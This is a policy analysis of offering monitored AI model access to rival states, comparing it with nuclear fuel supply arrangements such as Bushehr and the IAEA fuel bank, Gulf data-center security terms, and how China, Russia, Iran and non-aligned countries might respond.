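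Iran cites the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. This is one-sided, since Iran cancelled first, but Iran is right that part-ownership gave it no control once relations worsened. The blocked dividends are also a reason to keep any escrow deposit outside the supplier's country.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish a reactor at Bushehr that a German contractor had abandoned after the Iranian revolution. In February 2005 Russia promised to supply fuel for ten years, and Iran promised to return the spent fuel so that it could not extract plutonium for a bomb.

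Russia's fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor was ready in April 2005, but the first shipment left only in December 2007 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran*, 2008). Russia blamed delays in the project on late payments, while Iran blamed Western pressure (World Nuclear News, *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*). American and European officials suspected that Moscow was slowing the work to put pressure on Tehran (Kerr, *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*). Iran probably lost little electricity because of the late fuel, since the reactor was far behind schedule and reached the grid only in 2011. But Iran could not tell whether a delay was commercial or political, and users of a hosted model would have the same difficulty if their service became slower.

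Iran accepted Russian fuel for its Bushehr reactor and went on enriching uranium. When the fuel arrived, Russia's foreign ministry said that Iran no longer had any need to enrich, but an Iranian official answered that the delivery had nothing to do with enrichment, according to Iran Watch's *Russia Supplies Fuel for Iran's Bushehr Reactor* (2007).

Russia has since been a fairly dependable supplier. It evacuated most of its staff during the 2026 war and was sending specialists back by August, as World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026) reported. Operators refuelled the reactor and reconnected it to the grid in November, according to the Russian outlet Vesti.

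Little of the spent fuel appears to have been returned. An analyst's estimate in The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026) is that about 210 tonnes remain at the plant, roughly what such a reactor would have produced since 2011. In Alhurra's *Beyond Natanz*, Henry Sokolski, an American nuclear proliferation specialist, blamed the cost of moving it. So even a supplier with a clear interest in enforcing a safeguard may let it lapse because enforcement is expensive.

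### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a fuel bank that no single supplier controls. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan. That is enough to fill a typical large reactor once or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million for the bank, and governments pledged another $100 million.

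A state can buy from the bank only if it meets five conditions set by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest report on the state found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board, made up of 35 governments, is not considering any problem with inspections there.
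- The state has an agreement that lets the IAEA apply safeguards to the uranium.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. The buyer needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further or pass it on.

The plant's operator told Kazakh media that nobody had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The reserve is meant for emergencies and the ordinary market has kept reactors supplied, so the lack of requests does not make the bank a failure. But it means nobody has tested whether the director general would release fuel to a state that powerful governments wanted to punish.

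The IAEA nuclear fuel bank's rules make it unlikely to help a state that loses its supply for political reasons, because such a state will often already have a dispute before the IAEA's board, which disqualifies it. When the board approved the bank in 2010, doubts about Iran's nuclear programme ruled the country out as a customer, and Iran's envoy called the bank "a new problem", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. An AI guarantee that covered only states in good standing would fail a rival in the same way.

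A state that qualified for uranium from the bank might still be unable to fuel its reactors. The bank holds uranium, not finished fuel rods, and Trend pointed out that the few countries able to make the rods have not promised to do so. Similarly, a country that received model weights from a vault might be unable to run them if it could not buy chips.

The IAEA's board approved two other schemes. In one, Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The other, backed by Britain, is closer to what an AI recipient would want. Seed Daily reported that under this scheme, a supplier state promises "not to interrupt the supply of enrichment services" for non-commercial reasons. The promise explicitly rules out political cutoffs, but the recipient still has to trust the supplier to keep it.

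### Why few states gave up enrichment

Some early plans for fuel banks required recipients to give up enrichment, and many developing countries objected. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which these countries take to include making their own fuel. The plans also required them to make a permanent promise that was not required of states with enrichment plants.

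Eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Angarsk reserve in 2009. Horner reported in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that they feared losing the right to develop their own fuel production, even though the resolution stated that this right would not be affected. The text for the Kazakhstan bank went further and stated that buyers need not give up the right. It passed in 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. American lobbying and a change in the board's membership also helped, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The bank therefore became acceptable partly because it required so little of buyers, and its supporters can only hope that it makes enrichment seem unnecessary.

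At least one state accepted the stricter bargain. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it now has working reactors at Barakah. A South Korean company built them using a good deal of American technology, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026). But the Emirates were friendly with the United States and had no enrichment plant to close.

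For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia refused the same terms, which FPRI's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) calls the "gold standard". In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement that gives Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment of up to 20 percent, possibly with American technology, and in August it sent the agreement to Congress for a 90-day review. The Arms Control Association, which strongly opposes the deal, bases its account of these terms on the agreement's text. Other states could reasonably conclude that holding out gets them better terms, and a country considering an American offer of AI access might hold out too.

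### Why fuel is easier to guarantee than a model

A country can store nuclear fuel for years. If it has enough for three refuellings when its supplier stops deliveries, it has plenty of time to find another. A ministry can keep the answers a hosted model has already given it, but it would need a copy of the weights to generate new ones if the provider cut off access.

Weights are also more dangerous to store than reactor fuel. A recipient of weights can train away the model's refusals and make as many copies as it likes, whereas reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, and a state that receives 90 tonnes from a fuel bank cannot copy it.

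Recipients of AI access are better off than recipients of reactor fuel in one respect, because a ministry that loses its best model can usually carry on with a weaker one, while a reactor stops without fuel.

For a hosted model, the closest equivalent to a stockpile is a notice period before access ends, since 90 days' notice amounts to 90 days' supply. But the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can still cut off access early.

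### Terms that two wary governments might sign

The following terms would suit a rival that keeps its own AI programme and offers only concessions it can quickly take back. The figures are illustrative.

1. The provider's developers will give the recipient's named civilian agencies API access to each model they sell to the public, within 30 days of its release and up to ten million requests a day.
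2. The recipient will not steal weights or train competing models on the answers. *The provider would distrust this clause most.*
3. The recipient will help test models for their ability to assist with biological weapons, and may stop whenever its access stops.
4. The recipient may develop its own AI and keep a substitute model ready.
5. A classifier inside sealed hardware will check every request. Opening a flagged request will take two of three keys, held by the provider, the recipient and a panel.
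6. The provider may end the service for a reason on a published list, with 180 days' notice. During that time it may hold usage to the previous year's average.
7. In an emergency the provider may suspend a model immediately, but must offer its next best model in the meantime and give the panel its evidence within three days. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the panel extends it. *The recipient would distrust this clause most.*
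8. Each side will appoint one member of the panel, and those two will choose a chair from another country.
9. Each side will deposit $1 billion in a third country. The panel may award a deposit as compensation for a wrongful cutoff or a proven breach of clause 2.

The provider could rarely prove a breach of clause 2. It might sign anyway, because refusing access would not stop the copying that already happens.

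Clause 7 lets the provider switch off a model before arguing its case. Two weeks could be long enough for a cyberattack, and if the provider ignored the panel's ruling, nobody could force it to restore the service. A careful recipient would therefore use the service only for work that its substitute model could take over the same day.

The terms do not include a sealed copy of the weights. A recipient would want one because of clause 7, but a provider that expected breaches of clause 2 would be very unlikely to agree to this.

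## Security terms for Gulf data centers

American companies already supply advanced AI abroad under negotiated security terms. The examples closest to the proposal are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which host American chips. Both countries are friendly with the United States, so it is unlikely to accept weaker terms from a rival.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The deal was political as well as commercial, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. It came with what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it. Microsoft also consulted Republicans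 and Democrats in Congress and changed the draft in response.

The agreement binds Microsoft and G42 to meet or exceed American standards on physical and computer security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft listed these subjects in November 2025 but did not give the detailed requirements. It mentioned auditing standards but did not say who carries out the audits.

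G42 also had to loosen its ties with China. The company reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, according to *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024). Microsoft still complained about how long the chip licences took. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government cited the delays as evidence that the United States was an arrogant and unreliable partner.

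By November 2025 Microsoft had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip used here as a unit of measurement. Licences granted that September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft says it uses these chips to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If it means this literally, copies of closed American models are already in Emirati data centers, because a chip has to load a model's weights to run it. Microsoft does not say which models they are or how it protects the weights.

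### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about a thousand times what Britain's main AI supercomputer draws. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus, American companies help operate it, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the computing power. The two governments promised to improve identity checks on customers, and the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips.

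These checks matter more because the campus is also meant to serve customers outside the UAE. The American companies plan to sell services across the area within 3,200 kilometres of the country, where nearly half the world's population lives.

In return for its place in the American system, the UAE made promises about security. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

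The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt project. G42's partners on it include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. That would give the UAE national access on the scale that supporters of the proposal imagine, but the models would run on machines inside its own borders.

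### From chip licences to a list of approved buyers

The campus plan did not itself authorize chip exports. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe and was still discussing with them.

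The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimated that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the initial 35,000 would fill only about 70 megawatts. The memo broadly favoured the sales but recommended that the department publish its requirements and set a timetable for deliveries.

In July 2026 the department largely replaced case-by-case licences for the UAE with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

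- Emirati government agencies can, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors cannot, unless they are on the list themselves.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can, along with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company, can until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must become American companies or apply again.

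Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

The same rule moved the UAE into a group of close partners for military and other sensitive exports. The UAE is the only member outside the international export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Saudi Arabia is not in the group. The UAE's record on protecting chips was only part of the reason for its good terms. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's own export controls and an American export control officer stationed there, but also Emirati help in the war against Iran, trade, and Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion.

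### Construction and the Iran war

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

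Sources told Reuters that the UAE now expected to spread most of the 5-gigawatt project across several sites. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due by the end of the year when IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) appeared in mid-November. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that they were running. Even if they start on time, they will make up 4 percent of the planned campus.

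In November 2025 the Saudi company Humain said it would deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips and named xAI as the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data center, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Humain says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule despite the war.

Humain had much less than that in operation by late 2026. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by September, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that up to 250 megawatts more would follow from 2027. Humain had also started work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A separate 100-megawatt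 center in Riyadh was still at the tender stage in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

Humain's next Nvidia order is also small compared with the original figure. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put it at about 27,000 chips for up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with the first chips due by the end of 2026. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November, Humain arranged loans of up to $667 million. The loans cover chips for about 25 megawatts and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

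Neither G42 nor Humain has published how many of its 35,000 authorised chips have arrived. The security terms have been tested only lightly because the largest sites are unfinished, and a few thousand chips in one building are much easier to account for than hundreds of thousands spread across a country.

### Which terms are public

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Operators that already serve them have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)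 dates the rule's start to 19 November 2026, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027.

This rule appears to bind G42 as well. The July list exempts G42 from needing a licence to receive chips, but it does not override controls on how buyers use them, such as the November rule. G42 can import thousands of chips without a licence, but would probably need permission to rent many of them to a Chinese company.

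The table combines the published terms, most of which concern the UAE.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and operation | Microsoft has its own data centers. G42 builds the campus, and American companies help to run it. | Who has administrator access to the campus machines |
| Permitted users | On the campus, American cloud companies and approved providers | How a provider gets approval |
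| Chinese equipment | The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China, and G42 reportedly removed Huawei equipment. | How anyone checks that it stays out |
| Customer checks | Operators must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. | What evidence the Gulf operators ask for |
| Weights stored on site | General promises of physical and computer security | Which models are there, how the operators encrypt them, and what happens after a break-in |
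| Audits | Microsoft refers to auditing standards, and the Commerce Department monitors compliance. | Who inspects, how often, and what they have found |
| Penalties | The United States can blacklist offenders. A country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions and worse export terms. | Penalties in the agreements between companies |

Some secrecy is sensible, because a full description of the security measures would help someone trying to steal from the sites. But the Commerce Department could publish how often it inspects the sites and how many violations it has found without revealing how the security measures work. Without such figures, outsiders have to take the word of companies and governments that all want the deals to succeed.

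The terms also cover chips in much more detail than models. American officials designed them mainly to stop China from getting computing power, so they give less complete guidance on protecting a frontier model's weights in a building that a foreign state can enter.

### Doubts about enforcement

Critics mainly fear diversion to China. A Chinese company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi under another name without smuggling them out. This worry has some basis in Southeast Asia. Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in the region. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China.

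American officials argued about G42's earlier licences partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July list leaves no room for such debates inside the administration. Sceptical officials could previously object to each licence application before any chips were shipped, but now they have to find a problem after shipment.

Critics also question whether the administration would punish the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the sheikh behind G42 and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The July rule commits the government to "favorably review" chip licences involving MGX. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion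 in the exchange Binance. This is a good reason to want someone other than political appointees to enforce G42's terms, though none of it shows that G42 has broken them.

The host might also steal the models. Winter-Levy cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, which would have been easier at a data center in Saudi Arabia. Chinese spies can also operate more easily in the Gulf than in the United States, and Gulf governments have weaker programmes for detecting disloyal staff than America's Western allies have.

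Defenders of the deals reply that American companies keep control of the machines and that refusing to supply the Gulf would drive it toward China. Winter-Levy notes that while Saudi Arabia faced limits on American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu. Chinese suppliers might one day offer local data centers, which many governments would prefer to a remote American cloud. The Middle East Institute argues that the deals keep the region's computing tied to American technology.

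Control by American operators protects fairly well against diversion. The operator can see which account is using thousands of chips for months and can investigate the company behind it. A front company might still get through, but a large training run would be hard to disguise as a hospital's administrative computing. Operator control protects less well against theft by the host, because the operator's engineers live in the country on visas, its electricity comes from the local grid, and the local police work for the host.

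### What a host could seize

A country that hosts a data center could take it over if the provider cut off its service, whereas a recipient that only uses an API has no physical control of the machines. Winter-Levy cites Egypt's 1956 seizure of the Suez Canal as a precedent that could become relevant if AI infrastructure grows valuable enough.

A host state that seized the chips would gain substantial computing power. Humain's 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts come to about 320 per megawatt. At that density, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold around 64,000 chips, enough to run about 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 at the 64-chip minimum Moonshot recommends. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, so the host would not need to break the encryption on any American weights. It would only need the chips to work without their operator's cooperation, which the operator could try to prevent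 by locking them remotely.

Hosting data centers gives a recipient some protection against a cutoff that an API does not, because the provider stands to lose more if the host might respond by keeping the buildings. Microsoft alone had spent more than $4.6 billion on data centers in the UAE by the end of 2025 and plans to spend another $5.5 billion or more by the end of 2029. These data centers act somewhat like a deposit against a wrongful cutoff, except that the recipient already has them and no panel decides when it may keep them.

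Even so, seizure would make sense for the UAE only if its relationship with the United States had already collapsed. The American government puts the UAE's investments in the United States at over $1 trillion, about a hundred times what Microsoft plans to spend on the buildings. After a seizure, the UAE would get no more American chips, and the ones it had taken would soon be out of date.

Seizing a data center would also have been a poor response to the June 2026 cutoff, when Emirati customers lost access to Fable 5 despite the American chips in Abu Dhabi. No government would seize a data center to recover a model that might return in three weeks. Local hosting protects a country much better against a long break with the United States than against a sudden, temporary cutoff.

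Hosting also exposes the service to other countries' wars. A missile strike on a data center in Abu Dhabi could interrupt a service hosted there but not an API that runs in Texas, though it might damage the cables that carry the API's queries. If the host were a rival and went to war with the United States, the provider might consider destroying its own machines to keep the rival from using them.

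### Whether the terms would suit a rival

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no frontier AI program to give up, so the United States instead asked the UAE to break with Chinese suppliers. An inspector can walk through a data center and see whether the Huawei equipment is gone. The concessions the United States would want from China, such as not stealing weights or training models on saved answers, would be harder to verify by inspection.

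The Gulf states also want American protection. The UAE hosts American forces and has been under Iranian fire, so it would risk far more than its chip supply if it cheated. That gives it a strong reason to keep to the security terms, apart from any inspections. China does not rely on American troops for its defence, and American forces in Asia are there largely to deter it. Its incentive to keep an agreement would have to come from the value of the AI service and whatever else the two sides had specifically traded for it.

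A requirement for American operators would also be hard to extend to China. The UAE lets them into its most important data centers, and G42 may even become an American company to keep its place on the list. Beijing could not plausibly let one of its national laboratories become American, or let American engineers run machines that its ministries depend on. If Chinese staff ran the machines instead, the United States would lose the control that defenders of the Gulf deals rely on.

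Washington would have its own objection to hosting in China. China has its own models but is short of advanced chips, and a data center in Shanghai would put those chips within its reach. The United States already requires a licence to export such chips to Chinese companies, and wrote the November rule to stop them from renting large numbers abroad. Remote API access is the only form of the offer to China that fits this policy.

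Some of the Gulf terms could still be useful in an API agreement. The July list is a precedent for approving named customers for a limited time, though G42's 270 days would be too short for a ministry that needs a year to replace a service. The recipient could make a visible concession before the service starts, as G42 reportedly did with its Huawei equipment. The provider state could also station an official in the recipient's capital to investigate complaints, though a rival would suspect that official of spying.

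China would also compare its terms with the UAE's. An industry source told Winter-Levy that limits on each country's chips could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far the United States trusts each state. The UAE's armed forces can now buy advanced American chips without a licence. An offer of a monitored API with a quota for Chinese hospitals would look meagre by comparison, and Chinese officials might find it easier to refuse the offer than to defend it at home.

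The terms that made the Gulf acceptable to Washington as a host for data centers have made it much less useful as a neutral location. A data center in a neutral country could be a compromise because neither the provider nor the recipient would control the territory, and the Gulf is an obvious candidate because it has cheap energy and ties to both the United States and China. But the UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips. If running a model for someone counts as supplying computing power, a large service for Chinese companies would also need an American license under the November rule.

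## Which rivals would accept the offer

A government with a good model of its own gains little from access to a slightly better one. How much a rival would want the American offer therefore depends on what it could use instead, which for most states is now a Chinese open-weight model.

### How far Chinese models trail

The most detailed recent comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. It uses ExploitBench, a test on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that also gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, scored 32 percent, and the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 24 percent. The Decoder noted that neither model managed the full exploits that the leading American models achieve.

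On the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Chinese open-weight models had gained six steps in the month between the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but were still more than 11 steps behind the American models.

These results overstate what a monitored customer would gain. The American models ran without some of their safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Under normal rules, an American model might refuse to do work for a ministry that Kimi K3 would at least try. The simulated network also had no defenders, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers last updated the assessment on 12 August, and developers in both countries have released newer models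 since.

The gap looks smaller when measured in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. But during those four months Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, which were far better at finding and exploiting flaws. A lag in months shows how long a recipient might wait for the same ability, but not how much more capable the newest models would be in the meantime.

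Some Chinese developers think they are further behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. Liang was talking about chips, whereas CAISI compared finished models. If computing power matters as much as Liang thinks, the gap between models could widen.

### What the gap is worth to different states

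Anyone can download Kimi K3, so China, Russia and a neutral country all have roughly the same fallback if they have the chips to run it. They differ much more in how much work they would trust an American service with.

The earlier examples of a hospital and a network defence agency can show the effect. The service is worth *v* = 100 a day to each, and the fallback *f* is worth 90 to the hospital and 40 to the agency. If a state entrusts a share *s* of its work to the service, it gains

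*s*(*v* − *f*)

a day. Suppose China would entrust half its everyday work to an American model but only 5 percent of its network defence. It would gain 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.

The table compares three states, using invented shares. In the "wider gap" column, the fallback is worth only 60 for everyday work and 10 for network defence. In the last column, China stops publishing its best models, and other states have to use older ones worth 75 for everyday work and 20 for network defence.

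| Recipient | Everyday work entrusted | Network defence entrusted | Gain at the present gap | Gain with a wider gap | Gain if China stops publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50% | 5% | 8 | 24.5 | 8 |
| Hostile state without strong models | 30% | None | 3 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Non-aligned state | 90% | 60% | 45 | 90 | 70.5 |

The non-aligned state gains more than five times as much as China from the same service, because it trusts the provider with more. A wider gap between the provider's model and a state's own makes the offer more attractive to all three, but it also makes a cutoff more harmful, since each would have a worse model to fall back on. A state should refuse if it gains less than it gives up in money, exposure and freedom of action. If the gain is only 3 or 8, those losses need not be large to justify refusing.

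### China

For everyday work, access would save China about half a year's wait. It would also let China use American chips, which it is short of, but a civilian quota would provide few of them. Ten million requests a day at 1,000 tokens each come to about 116,000 tokens a second. Assuming 64 chips running a model like Kimi K3 produce 5,000 tokens a second, China could do the same work with about 1,500 chips. The United States has authorised more than 20 times as many chips for each of two Gulf companies.

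Access to the best models for network defence would be worth much more. Anthropic reported that the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than they had in all of 2025. Chinese users get those fixes when they update Firefox, but American companies won't fix software that Chinese ministries wrote for themselves. According to Stan, Chinese officials privately fear that Mythos could become an offensive weapon. That fear explains why somebody in China's policy world asked for the model in Singapore, and why a ministry might hesitate to show it any code.

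China's recent behaviour suggests that it would turn down a general service. It can buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had ordered few because it was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is fairly strong evidence, because Washington could cut off an API account much more easily than it could take back a chip in a Chinese data center. Alibaba also banned its employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 July (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026), but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic's terms already excluded the company.

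The American government has made a similar choice about Chinese AI. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing could cite the same reasons to keep its ministries off American models, and Washington would find them hard to dispute.

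China might still accept a narrower offer. For example, an American model could look for flaws in open-source software that Chinese agencies use and report them to its maintainers. The code is already public, so China would reveal only which programs it cared about, and it would lose little if the service ended.

### Why Beijing prefers to hold the weights

Chinese writing suggests that better contract terms would not remove the main objection, which is that the provider could cut off access. In a June 2026 article that Cheung and Wang summarise, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei considered whether a closed model from a Chinese company would be safer than a foreign one. A Chinese model would keep data in the country and let the authorities supervise it, but its owner could still cut off the service. Scholars who see that risk in a Chinese company's API are very unlikely to trust an American one.

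Zhang and Xu are academics and do not set policy, but others have made similar arguments in official settings. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

Beijing also has an industrial reason to refuse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to run it well. They need the practice, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Every ministry that moved to an American API would be one fewer customer for those chips. Refusal is therefore reasonable even if the American service is better and nobody ever cuts it off, because China would be accepting somewhat worse answers now in exchange for independence later.

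Chinese law does not ban all foreign AI services. China's main generative AI rules, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, according to China Law Translate's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under Article 20, which PwC quotes, the internet regulator can have "technical measures" taken against a service from abroad that does not meet Chinese requirements, which in practice could mean blocking it.

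A closed service for named ministries might fall outside these rules, since the public could not use it. A service for all Chinese hospitals or universities would be more likely to fall under them. The developer of an American model would then have to censor its answers on forbidden political subjects, and might refuse. Both governments would therefore have to approve the service, and either could end it.

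### Russia and Iran

Neither Russia nor Iran has an AI developer near the frontier. There is little public evidence of what either government thinks of monitored access, so their likely answers have to be inferred from their circumstances.

Monitored access would help most in places that lack chips, because an API needs only an internet connection. A Russian university or an Iranian hospital can download Kimi K3 for free but may not have the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running it. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy such models on a scale that would threaten China. The same shortage limits how well a hostile state can use Chinese models at home.

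Using the service for government work would severely reduce a rival state's autonomy. The United States has been at war with Iran in 2026, and an Iranian agency that asked an American model to check its networks would be describing them to a company that must obey the US government. Russia has already lost access to SWIFT and the American card companies, so its officials would expect to lose an AI service in the next crisis. However good the service is, both states can reasonably refuse to use it for any work that must continue if access is cut off.

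They have less reason to stop a hospital from using it to translate medical papers. The hospital would reveal little, and could go back to a weaker model if the service ended. Such access might do some good, but it would give the United States almost no influence. Russia and Iran are probably like the rival in the theft example that wants a model mainly for its armed forces and would try to steal it however large its civilian quota was.

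Washington would also be reluctant to make the offer. When the government eased its limits on Mythos 5 in June, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI* mentioned concern about military intelligence users in Russia as well as China.

The alternative is to depend on Chinese models, which may become harder to access. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Beijing could make exceptions for friendly governments, but Russia or Iran would still need another state's permission.

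### A country courted by both powers

A non-aligned country with capable engineers but no frontier developer has the strongest reason to accept, because it would gain a lot and neither Washington nor Beijing is especially likely to single it out for a cutoff. India's requests for Mythos show that such demand exists.

Building its own frontier model is not a realistic alternative for a rival state. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to build one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to build one in three years.

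China is making a competing offer. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank Beijing founded a decade ago, but say its main benefit is access to models, which members can already download. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers worldwide have made more than 100,000 versions of Qwen.

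The Chinese offer also has a political purpose. Zhang argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". This approach may work slowly, but a country can keep using weights it has downloaded whatever it later thinks of the rules.

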